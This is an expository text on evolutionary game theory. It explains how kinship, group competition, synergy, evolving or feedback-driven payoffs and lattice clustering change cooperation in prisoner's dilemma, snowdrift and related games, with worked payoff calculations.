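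The choice of method matters even more when kinship and repetition act together. On its own, reciprocity can be stable once it is common, but it can't invade a population of defectors. *Evolution of Cooperation* reports that a little reciprocity greatly reduces the relatedness that cooperators need. In the five-round donation game with assortment, a rare cooperator meets its own type with probability r and gets 5, and otherwise meets a defector and gets -2, so it does better than the defectors once r exceeds 2/7. With a single round, r must exceed 2/3. Adding r times the partner's payoff instead leaves the threshold at 2/3 even over five rounds, because a rare cooperator still meets only defectors and never benefits from repeated mutual cooperation.

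### Competing groups

Taylor and Nowak also transform the payoff matrix to account for competition between groups. Their population consists of m groups of up to n players, who play only within their own group. Players with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and their offspring join the same group. A full group occasionally splits in two, and another group then dies out. Groups of cooperators grow faster, so they split more often.

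When selection is weak, splits are rare, and m and n are large, the combined effect is that of a single matrix, in which the two gains from defecting are

n(T - R) - m(R - P) and n(P - S) - m(R - P).

With n players per group and m groups, competition between groups subtracts the same amount from both gains from defecting. In the donation game, both gains become 2n - m, so the game turns directly into a harmony game when there are more than twice as many groups as players per group. In the blizzard game, the gains become 2n - m and n - m. With ten players per group, between 10 and 20 groups give a snowdrift game, and more than 20 give a harmony game. The sign of T + S - R - P again determines the path, as it does in Taylor and Nowak's matrix for networks.

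### Concern for the other player

People may also value the payoff of a partner they aren't related to. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, players give a weight δ to the partner's payoff and 1 - δ to their own. The resulting matrix is the same as for relatedness, with δ = r/(1 + r), so the donation game's threshold of r = 2/3 becomes δ = 2/5. The blizzard game becomes a snowdrift game when δ is between 1/4 and 1/2.

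In that model, however, players choose their moves by the weighted payoffs but reproduce according to the original ones, and δ itself evolves. A player who values its partner's success may therefore leave fewer offspring. The model also assumes that players know each other's δ and play an equilibrium of the game with the weighted payoffs.

In simulations with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, an initially selfish population evolved cooperation only when R was above 4, where R + P exceeds T + S. In that range, players with a moderate concern for others (δ) see a stag hunt. They cooperate with altruistic players and defect against selfish ones, so players benefit from being known as altruistic. Below R = 4, players with a moderate δ would see a snowdrift game, but they didn't spread because selfish defectors earned more. So although a fixed concern for others can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift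 game, an evolving concern did not do so here.

### Synergy and discounting

In *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006), the sign of T + S - R - P depends on whether each further contribution is worth less or more than the last. Each cooperator produces a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and the whole group, including the cooperator, shares the benefit equally. The first contribution is worth its full value, the second w times as much, and the third w² times as much. In a game between two players, T + S - R - P is positive if w is below 1 (discounting) and negative if w is above 1 (synergy). As an example of discounting, the first food that yeast cells release may be vital, but more food is of little use to cells that can't take it in.

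For two players, the payoffs are

R = (1 + w)b/2 - c, S = b/2 - c, T = b/2, P = 0.

Here b is the total benefit, and each player receives half of it. S exceeds P if c < b/2, and T exceeds R if c > wb/2. The game is therefore a snowdrift game when wb/2 < c < b/2, which is possible only with discounting. For example, b = 6, c = 2 and w = 1/3 give the snowdrift game with R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0.

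Discounting alone can't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, because a snowdrift game requires c < b/2, which doesn't depend on w. With b = 6 and c = 4, a lone cooperator gets -1 whatever w is. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 2 at w = 1, and a stag hunt with R = 3.5 at w = 1.5. Lowering w only reduces R, until two cooperators do no better than two defectors. To reach a snowdrift game, c must fall below 3 or b must rise above 8, and w must also be in the right range.

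T + S - R - P equals (1 - w)b/2, so it is positive under discounting (w < 1) and negative under synergy (w > 1). Relatedness and group competition therefore take a prisoner's dilemma towards a snowdrift game under discounting and towards a stag hunt under synergy.

Making a large group smaller can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game without changing b, c or w, because each cooperator then keeps a larger share of its own contribution. N players are in a snowdrift game when w^(N - 1) < cN/b < 1. If c is a fifth of b and w = 1/2, a group of six is in a prisoner's dilemma, because each member's share of its own contribution, b/6, is less than the cost. Groups of four and three are in a snowdrift game, with 14 and 45 per cent cooperators respectively in a well-mixed population. In a pair, cooperating is always the better choice.

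Hauert put this model on a lattice, with groups of five and a form of proportional imitation, and compared three games in which half of a well-mixed population would cooperate. On the lattice, only about a third of players cooperated at w = 0. The lattice made little difference at w = 0.5, and at w = 0.8 defectors survived only in patches.

### Payoffs that evolve

Natural selection can also change payoffs by acting on the traits that determine them. *The Evolution of Payoff Matrices* (Akçay and Roughgarden, 2011) models animals that adjust their behaviour to pursue their goals within a lifetime, while genes that affect the payoffs spread or disappear over generations. Mutants that give their partners an incentive to cooperate can invade a population playing a prisoner's dilemma, and the resulting game resembles the hawk-dove game. For a large class of mutants, the different genes then coexist,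 so animals in the same population play different games.

An incentive can have this effect if, for example, every player pays t to any partner who cooperates. Two cooperators pay each other, so R stays the same, while S rises by t and T falls by t. In the blizzard game, a payment between 1 and 2 produces a snowdrift game. In the donation game, both gains from defecting fall to zero at t = 2, so the game becomes a harmony game directly. The payment leaves T + S unchanged, and the sign of T + S - R - P again determines which type of game comes next.

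The evolving trait can also be physical. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, let fighting ability evolve, which changes the chance of winning a fight and the cost of losing one. In *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, by Király, Varga and Garay (2026), the evolving trait is the body size of predators that hunt herds in pairs. Each predator either stalks its prey or chases it openly. Chasing costs more but makes the partner's hunt more likely to succeed, so it is the cooperative move over most of the range.

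In their numerical example, a predator of size m catches prey of size m³ but can eat only m. It eats everything it catches up to m = 1, but above that it leaves meat for an unsuccessful partner. The leftovers especially help a lone chaser, because its stalking partner often makes a kill. S therefore rises above P, and the game becomes a snowdrift game. The payoffs in the table follow from their formulas.

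| Size | R: both chase | S: chases beside a stalker | T: stalks beside a chaser | P: both stalk | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | -0.03 | 0.22 | -0.02 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.05 | snowdrift |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.14 | harmony, on the border |

Predators that start above a size m of about 0.58 keep growing, because the extra food outweighs the extra cost. They leave the prisoner's dilemma at m = 1 and the snowdrift game at about m = 1.41, where one kill feeds both hunters. Predators that start smaller shrink and never enter the prisoner's dilemma.

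The last step depends on R and T being equal, which results from the chosen success rates. A stalker paired with a chaser succeeds with probability 0.425. Raising this to 0.43 would keep T slightly above R at every larger size, so the game would remain a snowdrift game, although fewer than 2 per cent of hunts would involve stalking at the largest sizes. The step from the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game depends less on the exact numbers, since it requires only leftovers that an unsuccessful partner can eat. Király and colleagues present the model as a demonstration, not a description of real lions. It assumes a well-mixed, asexual population in which behaviour evolves much faster than size.

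### Payoffs that respond to behaviour

Behaviour can also change the payoffs directly, rather than through an evolving trait. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) defines one game for a population with no cooperators and another for a population of only cooperators. The payoffs at any moment are a weighted average of the two games' payoffs, where the weight on the second game is the share of cooperators.

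For example, suppose R = 1 and P = 0 throughout, and the game is a snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5 when nobody cooperates and a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2 and S = -1 when everybody does. With fixed payoffs, a well-mixed population would settle at 50 per cent cooperators in the first game and none in the second. With the feedback, it settles at about 22 per cent and plays a snowdrift game with T = 1.61 and S = 0.17.

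When payoffs change with the share of cooperators, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors can occur in a stag hunt as well as in a snowdrift game. If the game without cooperators is instead a harmony game with T = 0.25 and S = 0.4, the population settles at about 34 per cent cooperators, where the game is a stag hunt with T = 0.85 and S = -0.08. A stag hunt with fixed payoffs has no stable mixture, but in this case a rise in cooperation moves the payoffs towards the prisoner's dilemma, which brings the share of cooperators back down. Quetti and colleagues call such cases chimera games. If the payoffs respond with a long enough delay, the share of cooperators oscillates instead of settling.

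The outcome depends on the direction of the feedback. When more cooperation moves the game towards a harmony game, where the incentive to cooperate is equally strong whether the other player cooperates or defects, Quetti and colleagues find no stable mixture, and the population ends up all cooperating or all defecting.

*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) assumes a more drastic response. The ordinary payoffs apply when everyone cooperates, and the payoffs of cooperators and defectors are swapped when nobody does. In between, the payoffs are again a weighted average. This multiplies the usual difference between cooperators' and defectors' average payoffs by 2x - 1, where x is the share of cooperators, so the difference changes sign when less than half the population cooperates.

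In a prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperators then falls when it is above one half and rises when it is below, so a well-mixed population settles at one half. At that point the two sets of payoffs cancel out and a player earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma but has not become a snowdrift game.

Cooperation can do worse in the snowdrift game under this feedback, because the reversal removes the advantage that rare cooperators usually have. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 4.5 and P = 0, a well-mixed population settles at half cooperators if it starts with more than 40 per cent, but loses them all if it starts with fewer. Chen and colleagues also simulated the model on a lattice with four neighbours per player and the Fermi rule. Clustering let cooperators survive in both games, at about 35 per cent of players in the prisoner's dilemma and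 18 per cent in the snowdrift game.

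## How does clustering keep cooperators alive in the prisoner's dilemma?

A player on a lattice can only copy its neighbours, so every new cooperator appears next to an existing one. Cooperators therefore collect in patches, where they receive more help than defectors do. Cooperators and defectors compete only along the edges of these patches, so the players there determine whether the extra help makes up for the payoff cooperators give up by cooperating.

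### Nowak and May's experiment

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperators can survive on a lattice without memory, reputation or kinship. In their model, each player has eight neighbours and follows unconditional imitation. All players revise their moves at once, so the starting pattern determines everything that follows. The game is the borderline game, with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T between 1 and 2. With n cooperating neighbours, a cooperator earns n and a defector earns nT.

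Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, describes how the patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 players change as T rises.

| T | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | mostly cooperators, with static lines of defectors and single defectors that grow into squares of nine and shrink back |
| 1.35 | mostly cooperators, with a network of defectors whose lines pulsate between one and three cells wide |
| 1.55 | mostly cooperators, with an irregular, static network of defectors |
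| 1.65 | mostly defectors, with clusters of cooperators that grow, collide and break up |
| 1.70 | mostly defectors, with a few static clusters of cooperators |

The constant movement at T = 1.65 arises because cooperators advance along straight edges and retreat at corners. Take a large square of defectors surrounded by cooperators. A defector at its corner has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. The cooperators next to it have other neighbours, deeper in cooperating territory, who earn the maximum of 8, so they copy the defector only if 5T > 8, or T > 1.6. Along a straight edge, a defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T, while the cooperators facing it earn 5. The defector switches to cooperation if T is below 5/3, or about 1.67.

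Between these two values, the share of cooperators settles at about 30 per cent from most starting patterns. Even a single defector in a population of cooperators grows into an elaborate symmetrical pattern and produces this share. Outside this range, the final share depends heavily on the starting pattern. If players also play against themselves, as in some of Nowak and May's simulations, each cooperator earns 1 more and the range shifts to T between 1.8 and 2.

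In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) repeated the experiment without self-play, running it 1,000 times at each value of T. After about 100 rounds, cooperators made up 43 per cent of players at T = 1.60, 21 per cent at T = 1.65 and 0.02 per cent at T = 1.67. The figure at T = 1.65 is lower than Nowak's, probably because many clusters were still growing when the runs stopped.

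Above T = 5/3, every surviving cluster was a filled rectangle at least three cells wide and long. The smallest such block lasts because of the payoffs in and around it. The nine plain numbers are the cooperators' payoffs, and the multiples of T are those of the surrounding defectors.

```
  T   2T   3T   2T    T
 2T    3    5    3   2T
 3T    5    8    5   3T
 2T    3    5    3   2T
  T   2T   3T   2T    T
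```

If T is below 5/3, the cooperators who earn 5 do better than any defector nearby, so the defectors facing them switch and the block grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block stays the same size. All eight outer cooperators are neighbours of the central one, who earns 8, so they never copy a defector. A two-by-two block has no such centre. Its members earn 3 each and the defectors beside it earn 2T, so it disappears once T exceeds 3/2.

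Such blocks rarely form from a random start. At T = 1.67, the share of 0.02 per cent is about two cooperators per grid on average. A block needs nine, so at most about a quarter of the runs can have kept any cooperators. Segovia-Martin also finds that the decline begins before the blocks stop growing. At lower T, irregular patches grow into large clusters, but from about T = 1.6 they stall or break up.

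On a random network with eight neighbours per player, where compact blocks can't form, the cooperators that survived at high T mostly formed stars. In the simplest star, one cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours, who have no links to any other cooperators. As in the blocks, the central player's payoff of 8 keeps all its neighbours cooperating. This protection depends on unconditional imitation.

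### Payoffs at the edge of a cluster

In the donation game, unlike the borderline game, a player facing a defector earns less by cooperating than by defecting. The payoffs can be written as R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + u and P = u, where u = c/b. With eight neighbours, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n, and a defector with m cooperating neighbours earns m(1 + u) + (8 - m)u = m + 8u. The cooperator therefore earns more only if n - m exceeds 8u, which requires it to have at least one more cooperating neighbour than the defector.

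| Position of the cooperator | Its payoff | Payoff of the defector beside it | Cooperator ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone among defectors | 0 | 1 + 8u | never |
| in a line one cell wide | 2 | 3 + 8u | never |
| in a two-by-two block | 3 | 2 + 8u | u < 1/8 |
| on a flat edge | 5 | 3 + 8u | u < 1/4 |
| next to a lone defector | 7 | 8 + 8u | never |

Thin clusters of cooperators fail however low the cost of cooperating, because a defector beside a line of cooperators has three of them as neighbours, while each cooperator in the line has only two cooperating neighbours. On a flat edge, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and the defector facing it has three.

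Surviving clusters are compact because thin ones can't recover from damage. In a strip two cells wide, each cooperator also has five cooperating neighbours, but if one of them defects, it earns 5 + 8u while the cooperators next to it earn only 4 each. A defector in the edge of a broad cluster also earns 5 + 8u, but the three cooperators behind it earn 7 each, so it may copy one of them and close the gap as long as u is below 1/4.

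However, flat edges don't stay flat if players compare themselves with one random neighbour. Suppose u is below 1/4 and one defector on the edge has just become a cooperator.

```
 D   D   D   D   D
 D   D  [C] [D]  D
 C   C   C   C  [C]
 C   C   C   C   C
```

The new cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector in brackets beside it now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4 + 8u, so the new cooperator may switch back to defection. If u is above 1/8, this defector also earns more than the bracketed cooperator on the old edge, who gets 5. That cooperator was safe while the edge was straight, because no defector next to it earned more than 3 + 8u, but the advance can put it at risk of switching to defection.

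EvoLudo shows the same sequence in a simulation that starts with a broad stripe of cooperators, at a cost just low enough for them to survive. Defectors can't get through the straight edge, and cooperators begin to expand. They advance unevenly, which makes the edge ragged, and defectors then invade. Small compact clusters break away and move among the defectors. Growing clusters often split in two, while shrinking ones are likely to vanish because fewer of their members have mostly cooperating neighbours.

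### Pair approximation and Hamilton's rule

Pair approximation estimates the average neighbourhoods of cooperators and defectors, whereas calculations by hand deal with one shape at a time. Its equations track how often neighbouring players both cooperate, both defect or make different moves, but leave out larger patterns. Let p be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q the probability that a defector's neighbour does. In a well-mixed population p equals q, so p - q measures assortment.

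For four neighbours and weak selection, when payoffs hardly affect who copies whom, p - q follows from counting the links between cooperators. A defector who copies a cooperator gains a link to that cooperator and, on average, links to 3q cooperators among its other three neighbours. A cooperator who copies a defector breaks 3p such links. Since the two changes are about equally common, the number of links is steady when

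1 + 3q = 3p, so p - q = 1/3.

On average, a cooperator therefore has 4/3 more cooperating neighbours than a defector. In the donation game, it receives 4b/3 more from its neighbours than a defector does, but loses 4c by helping them. If cooperators competed with defectors from the whole population, they would spread when b/3 > c. This is Hamilton's rule with p - q, here 1/3, in place of relatedness.

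Under the Fermi rule or proportional imitation, a cooperator on a lattice competes with a neighbouring defector, who also benefits from the cluster. On average, the cooperator's other three neighbours include one more cooperator than the defector's other three, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help on average, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by 4c, the full cost of helping its four neighbours.

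Under the death-birth rule, the neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it, and on a four-neighbour lattice they aren't neighbours of each other. The cooperator therefore still has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It receives b more than the defector but loses 4c by helping its own four neighbours, so cooperators spread if b > 4c.

| A cooperator competes with | Extra cooperating neighbours | Cooperators spread if |
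|---|---|---|
| a random defector in the population | 4/3 | b > 3c |
| a defector on the far side of an empty site | 1 | b > 4c |
| a defector next to it | 0 | never |

For k neighbours, the same calculation under the death-birth rule gives b > kc, the condition Hauert reports in *Evolutionary Dynamics*. Rewritten as b/k > c, this is a spatial form of Hamilton's rule, with 1/k in place of relatedness. More neighbours make cooperation harder because a cooperator incurs c once for each neighbour, while its average advantage remains one extra cooperating neighbour.

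Competition among cooperators also limits the gain from clustering, because much of the benefit goes to players who can't use it to spread cooperation. A cooperator deep inside a cluster earns a high payoff, but its neighbours already cooperate, so nothing changes when they copy it. Only cooperators at the edge can convert defectors, and they earn less.

The table assumes weak selection. If players respond more strongly to payoffs, cooperators can form better-protected clusters than the approximation assumes and can survive even when competing with neighbouring defectors. Doebeli and Hauert report that pair approximation agrees fairly well with simulations in several models. It is less reliable on square lattices because it ignores loops of neighbours. Hauert and Szabó (2025) find in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices* that, in the donation game, pair approximation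 greatly overestimates the range of costs at which cooperators and defectors coexist. An approximation that follows blocks of four sites instead underestimates the range of u over which cooperators survive. It predicts that their share falls suddenly from 21 per cent to zero at u = 0.0039, whereas in simulations they decline gradually and survive to a higher u.

Compact clusters aren't always the best protection for cooperators. Doebeli and Hauert note that cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma survive over a wider range of payoffs on random networks with a fixed number of neighbours than on lattices, although compact clusters form less easily on those networks. Under unconditional imitation, the results are more mixed. In Segovia-Martin's simulations, cooperation on the random network starts to fall when the temptation to defect, T, is about 1.10, well before it collapses on the lattice,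 but at high T slightly more cooperators survive on the random network than on the lattice.

### How a few cooperators invade

Under Nowak and May's rules, a lone cooperator always disappears in the next round, but a two-by-two block grows if T is below 3/2. For T between 3/2 and 5/3, Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that travels through defectors without growing. When two walkers meet, they can start a cluster that spreads across the grid.

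*Spatial Invasion of Cooperation* (Langer, Nowak and Hauert, 2008) examines how a few cooperators spread among defectors. In a successful invasion, cooperators and defectors quickly reach a local balance, and the area in which they are mixed then expands at a steady rate. The proportions of cooperators and defectors within this area are a good estimate of their final proportions in the whole population.

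The shape of the invasion depends on the payoffs. When conditions favour cooperation, cooperators usually form a single growing cluster with specks of defectors inside it. When conditions are harsher, they form separate compact clusters, which reduce their contact with defectors. Fu and colleagues later studied the snowdrift game in the same way.

### Where cooperators die out

As the cost rises, cooperators become rarer and finally disappear. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke (1998) measured this decline in the borderline game. Players follow the Fermi rule, revise their moves one at a time and also play against themselves. The randomness in copying is set by a noise level K, which is 1/β in the earlier notation, so more noise means a weaker response to payoffs. With four neighbours and K = 0.1, cooperators die out at T = 1.847. At K = 0.5, they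 die out at T = 1.664 and take over the whole population below T = 1.269.

The decline is gradual but becomes steeper near the threshold. The share of cooperators is roughly proportional to the distance from the threshold, raised to the power 0.58. Reducing this distance to a tenth of its value therefore cuts the share of cooperators to about a quarter of what it was. Physicists call such a change a phase transition, because the population passes from a state where both moves persist to one where only defection remains.

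The same power describes many processes that spread from site to site but can't restart after dying out, such as infection. This group is called directed percolation, after a model of liquid seeping through a porous material. Clusters of cooperators behave similarly, because they move, divide, merge and disappear, and imitation can't create new cooperators once none remain. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* finds a transition to universal defection on other lattices too, including the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons.

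Hauert and Szabó find the same kind of transition in the donation game without self-play. With four neighbours and K = 0.1, where K applies to payoffs divided by b, cooperators disappear above u = 0.0211, so they survive only if the benefit is at least 47 times the cost. On the T-S plane, with R = 1 and P = 0, the threshold is at T = 1.02 and S = -0.02, very close to the point where cooperation costs nothing.

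This is far below the limit calculated for a flat edge. With four neighbours, a cooperator on a flat edge earns 3 and the defector facing it earns 1 + 4u, so the cooperator earns more as long as u is below 1/2. But random copying soon produces notches in the edge. A defector in a notch one cell wide has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 + 4u, while the cooperator at the bottom of the notch earns 3, so the defector earns more whenever u is positive.

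Randomness also narrows the range of T over which cooperators survive in the borderline game. With eight neighbours and self-play, cooperators can survive under Nowak and May's deterministic rules until T reaches 2, and beyond that if they are in suitable blocks. Szabó and Tőke found that cooperators die out before T reaches 1.4 at all three noise levels tested (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). Random copying breaks up the straight edges along which cooperators would otherwise advance.

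Finding the threshold takes very large simulations because a small population can lose its last cooperators by chance. Near the threshold, Hauert and Szabó needed grids of more than 1,000 by 1,000 players and over a million generations, both to let the population settle and to measure the average.

The threshold also depends on the noise level K. In the donation game, Hauert and Szabó find that cooperators survive at the highest cost when K is about 0.3. The threshold falls towards zero as K becomes very large, which agrees with the weak-selection calculation for neighbours who compete directly. Under the Fermi rule on this lattice, it also falls towards zero as K approaches zero, so a stronger response to payoffs helps cooperators only up to a point.

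## Why do cooperators form thin branches in the snowdrift game?

In the donation game, cooperators in a line one cell wide always earn less than the defectors beside them. In the snowdrift game they can earn more, because a cooperator also gains from meeting defectors. Lines and even single cooperators can therefore survive and spread, but the gaps between them are hard to fill.

### Hauert and Doebeli's simulations

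Killingback and Doebeli put the snowdrift game on a lattice in the 1990s, according to Doebeli and Hauert's review, but they were interested in strategies such as Retaliator, which cooperates until its opponent defects. Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 paper, *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, compared the level of cooperation on a lattice with the well-mixed level of 1 - v. It covered pure strategies, where each player always cooperates or always defects, and mixed strategies, where each player cooperates with its own fixed probability.

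The companion tutorial on EvoLudo covers square lattices with four or eight neighbours, triangular lattices with three and hexagonal lattices with six. When a player revises its move, every neighbour that earned more has a chance of taking over the site. The chance is the difference in payoff divided by the largest difference the game allows, which is T - P in the snowdrift game. If two neighbours have chances of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the player keeps its move with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Otherwise one of the two takes over, and the first is twice as likely to do so. The review describes a simpler version in which the player compares its average payoff with that of one random neighbour.

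With pure strategies, the lattice had more cooperators than a well-mixed population only when the cost ratio v was very low. At moderate v it had fewer, and at high v the cooperators died out, although a well-mixed population would have kept some. The pattern was the same on all four lattices and under both synchronous and asynchronous updating. Roca and colleagues later objected that the pattern depends on the imitation rule.

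Hauert reports that, with mixed strategies, the lattice increased cooperation in the snowdrift game under asynchronous updating and reduced it under synchronous updating. In a well-mixed population, pure and mixed strategies give the same result.

Hauert and Doebeli attribute the loss of cooperators to the shape of their clusters. In the snowdrift game, a player gets a higher payoff by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so a lone cooperator can grow into a tree-like cluster but not a compact one. The branches have a long border with the defectors, who can therefore exploit more cooperators.

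This explanation is incomplete, because the players in these simulations copy successful neighbours without working out whether the opposite move would earn them more. Branches can form only if the cooperators in them earn more than the defectors next to them, so we need to calculate the payoffs at the border.

### What a cooperating neighbour is worth

With eight neighbours and the payoffs R = 1, S = 1 - v, T = 1 + v and P = 0, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns

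n + (8 - n)(1 - v) = 8 - (8 - n)v,

and a defector with m cooperating neighbours earns m(1 + v). If one more neighbour cooperates, a cooperator gains v and a defector gains 1 + v. In the donation game both would gain 1, in the scaling with R = 1 and S = 0.

Having cooperators nearby is therefore worth much more to a defector than to a cooperator. When b = 3 and c = 2, so that v = 1/2, a cooperator earns 4 when surrounded by defectors and 8 when surrounded by cooperators, while a defector earns 0 and 12 respectively. Cooperators compete best against defectors that have few other cooperators to exploit.

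| Position of the cooperator | Its payoff | Payoff of the defector beside it | Cooperator ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone among defectors | 8 - 8v | 1 + v | v < 7/9 |
| at the tip of a thin branch | 8 - 7v | 1 + v, in front of the tip | v < 7/8 |
| in a line one cell wide | 8 - 6v | 3 + 3v | v < 5/9 |
| in such a line, one cell away from another | 8 - 6v | 6 + 6v, in the gap | v < 1/6 |
| in a two-by-two block | 8 - 5v | 2 + 2v | v < 6/7 |
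| on a flat edge | 8 - 3v | 3 + 3v | v < 5/6 |
| next to a lone defector | 8 - v | 8 + 8v | never |

Between v = 1/6 and v = 5/9, a line of cooperators can spread sideways into a region of defectors, but it can't fill the last gap between it and another line, because a defector in that gap has six cooperating neighbours, three on each side, and earns more than any of them.

Cooperators become rarer because a front never advances evenly, and the defectors left in its notches have so many cooperating neighbours that they outearn the cooperators. Defectors pushing back straight fronts can't explain the decline, because cooperators on a straight front earn more than the defectors facing them up to v = 5/6, which is beyond the point at which cooperators die out in simulations.

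### How a branch grows and breaks

The map below shows the payoffs at v = 1/2 around a branch two cells long that has grown out of a broad area of cooperators. The cooperators' payoffs are in brackets.

```
  0.0    1.5    1.5    1.5    0.0
  0.0    3.0   [4.5]   3.0    0.0
  4.5    7.5   [6.0]   7.5    4.5
 [6.5]  [7.0]  [7.0]  [7.0]  [6.5]
 [8.0]  [8.0]  [8.0]  [8.0]  [8.0]
```

The cooperator at the tip earns 4.5, more than the defectors in front of it (1.5) and directly beside it (3.0), so those defectors may copy it and make the branch longer or wider. Each defector at the foot of the branch has five cooperating neighbours and earns 7.5, more than any of them, so cooperators in the branch or on the old edge may copy it. This deepens the notch and can cut off the branch.

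In the donation game, the branch could not grow from its tip. The cooperator at the tip would get nothing from the seven defectors around it and earn 1 in total, while the defector in front of it would earn 1 + 8u. In the snowdrift game, the cooperator gets 1 - v from each of those seven defectors.

Both the growth and the damage at the foot depend on the cost. If v is above 3/7, the defector at the foot earns more than each of its cooperating neighbours. If v is below 1/4, it earns less than each of them, and the corner tends to fill with cooperators. A branch one cell long does less damage because the defector beside it has four cooperating neighbours, but above v = 2/3 this defector also earns more than each of the four. Above that value, every new cooperator on a straight edge puts the cooperators already on that edge at risk.

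EvoLudo shows these events in a simulation that starts with a broad stripe of cooperators. The cost of cooperation is close to the highest at which they can survive. At first the stripe expands as it would in the prisoner's dilemma. Branches of cooperators then grow into the defectors' territory, and some break off. Even a single cooperator can persist after breaking off. Defectors enter through the ragged edge and reduce the stripe to a skeleton. After about 50 generations, cooperators and defectors are finely mixed.

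### Growing from a small seed

Fu and colleagues compared the two games by placing a small square of cooperators in a lattice of defectors. In the runs that illustrate the patterns, the square was five by five cells and the lattice 200 by 200. Players had eight neighbours, followed proportional imitation and revised their moves one at a time. Simulations with the Fermi rule supported the same conclusions. In both games, successful invasions went through the two stages Langer and colleagues had found, a quick local balance and then steady expansion.

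| | Donation game | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| One large cluster | u below 0.06, with strips of defectors inside | v below 0.35, with specks of defectors inside |
| Separate clusters | u from 0.06 to 0.15, compact | v from 0.35 to 0.78, branched and finally tiny |
| No cooperators | u above about 0.15 | v above about 0.78 |
| Typical cluster just before extinction | about 60 cooperators | one or two cooperators |

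The difference between strips and specks follows from the payoffs of two neighbouring defectors surrounded by cooperators. In the donation game each defector earns 7 + 8u, while the cooperators around them earn at most 7, so the pair can grow. In the snowdrift game each defector earns 7 + 7v, and a cooperator that touches both earns 8 - 2v. Below v = 1/9 the defectors earn less than all the cooperators around them, and one of the two soon switches back. A lone defector always outearns its neighbours, so one of them can still become a defector, but because one of the pair then switches back, the defector can move without multiplying, and two defectors that meet merge into one.

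This probably explains why almost everyone cooperated in the simulations when v was below about 0.1. A well-mixed population at v = 0.05 would settle at 95 per cent cooperators, so the lattice can add at most 5 percentage points. From 0.1 to 0.78 the lattice had fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population, often by more than 10 percentage points. Their share on the lattice fell faster from about v = 0.68 and reached zero at 0.78, where a well-mixed population would still have 22 per cent.

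The faster fall begins close to v = 2/3, where pairs of cooperators become vulnerable. Each member of a pair earns 8 - 7v, and a defector that touches both earns 2 + 2v, which is more than each cooperator earns when v is above 2/3. A pair may then lose a member, but the survivor can still convert a neighbour as long as v is below 7/9. Repeated growth and loss would leave many clusters of one or two cooperators, as Fu and colleagues saw at v = 0.7.

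The extinction threshold also follows from the case of a lone cooperator, which starts to earn less than the defectors around it at v = 7/9, or about 0.78. The simulations agree closely with this value.

Larger seeds didn't help above the threshold, although a flat edge still favours cooperators up to v = 5/6 and a two-by-two block up to 6/7. Fu and colleagues tried squares of 9, 25 and 225 cooperators, with 1,000 runs for each setting, and all failed. This is probably because a large cluster becomes ragged as soon as it advances. Defectors in the notches then break it into pieces that can no longer survive alone.

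In the donation game, the size of the seed made a large difference, especially near the threshold. Below u = 0.15, a big enough seed always succeeded, while small ones often died out. Fu and colleagues describe about 60 cooperators as the minimum size of a cluster that can survive near the threshold, but this figure is an average over the clusters in established populations, weighted toward larger clusters. An invasion can start with fewer cooperators, since a seed of 25 succeeded in their example at u = 0.14.

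### Measuring the shape of a cluster

To put a number on these shapes, Fu and colleagues count the links inside a cluster, I, and the links from its cooperators to defectors, O. The shape measure is

g = (2I - O)/(2I + O).

Each link between two cooperators counts twice, once for each of them. The measure g is therefore the fraction of the cooperators' neighbours who cooperate minus the fraction who defect. It ranges from -1, when all their neighbours defect, to 1, when all cooperate. For example, a two-by-two block of cooperators has 6 links between cooperators and 20 links to defectors, so g = (12 - 20)/32 = -0.25.

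| Cluster among defectors | g |
|---|---|
| one cooperator | -1 |
| two neighbouring cooperators | -0.75 |
| long line, one cell wide | -0.5 |
| two-by-two block | -0.25 |
| three-by-three block | 0.11 |
| eight-by-eight block | 0.64 |

The measure g depends on a cluster's size as well as its shape. A two-by-two block is the most compact arrangement of four cooperators, yet its g is negative. A fall in g can therefore mean that clusters have become thinner, smaller or both.

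In the donation game, the average g stayed above 0.5 for as long as cooperators survived, so at least three quarters of their neighbours were cooperators. Near the threshold, clusters had about 60 members. A solid square of 64 has a g of 0.64, which is not far above 0.5, so the clusters were compact. In the snowdrift game, g was close to 1 at low cost, fell to zero at about v = 0.32 and then became negative.

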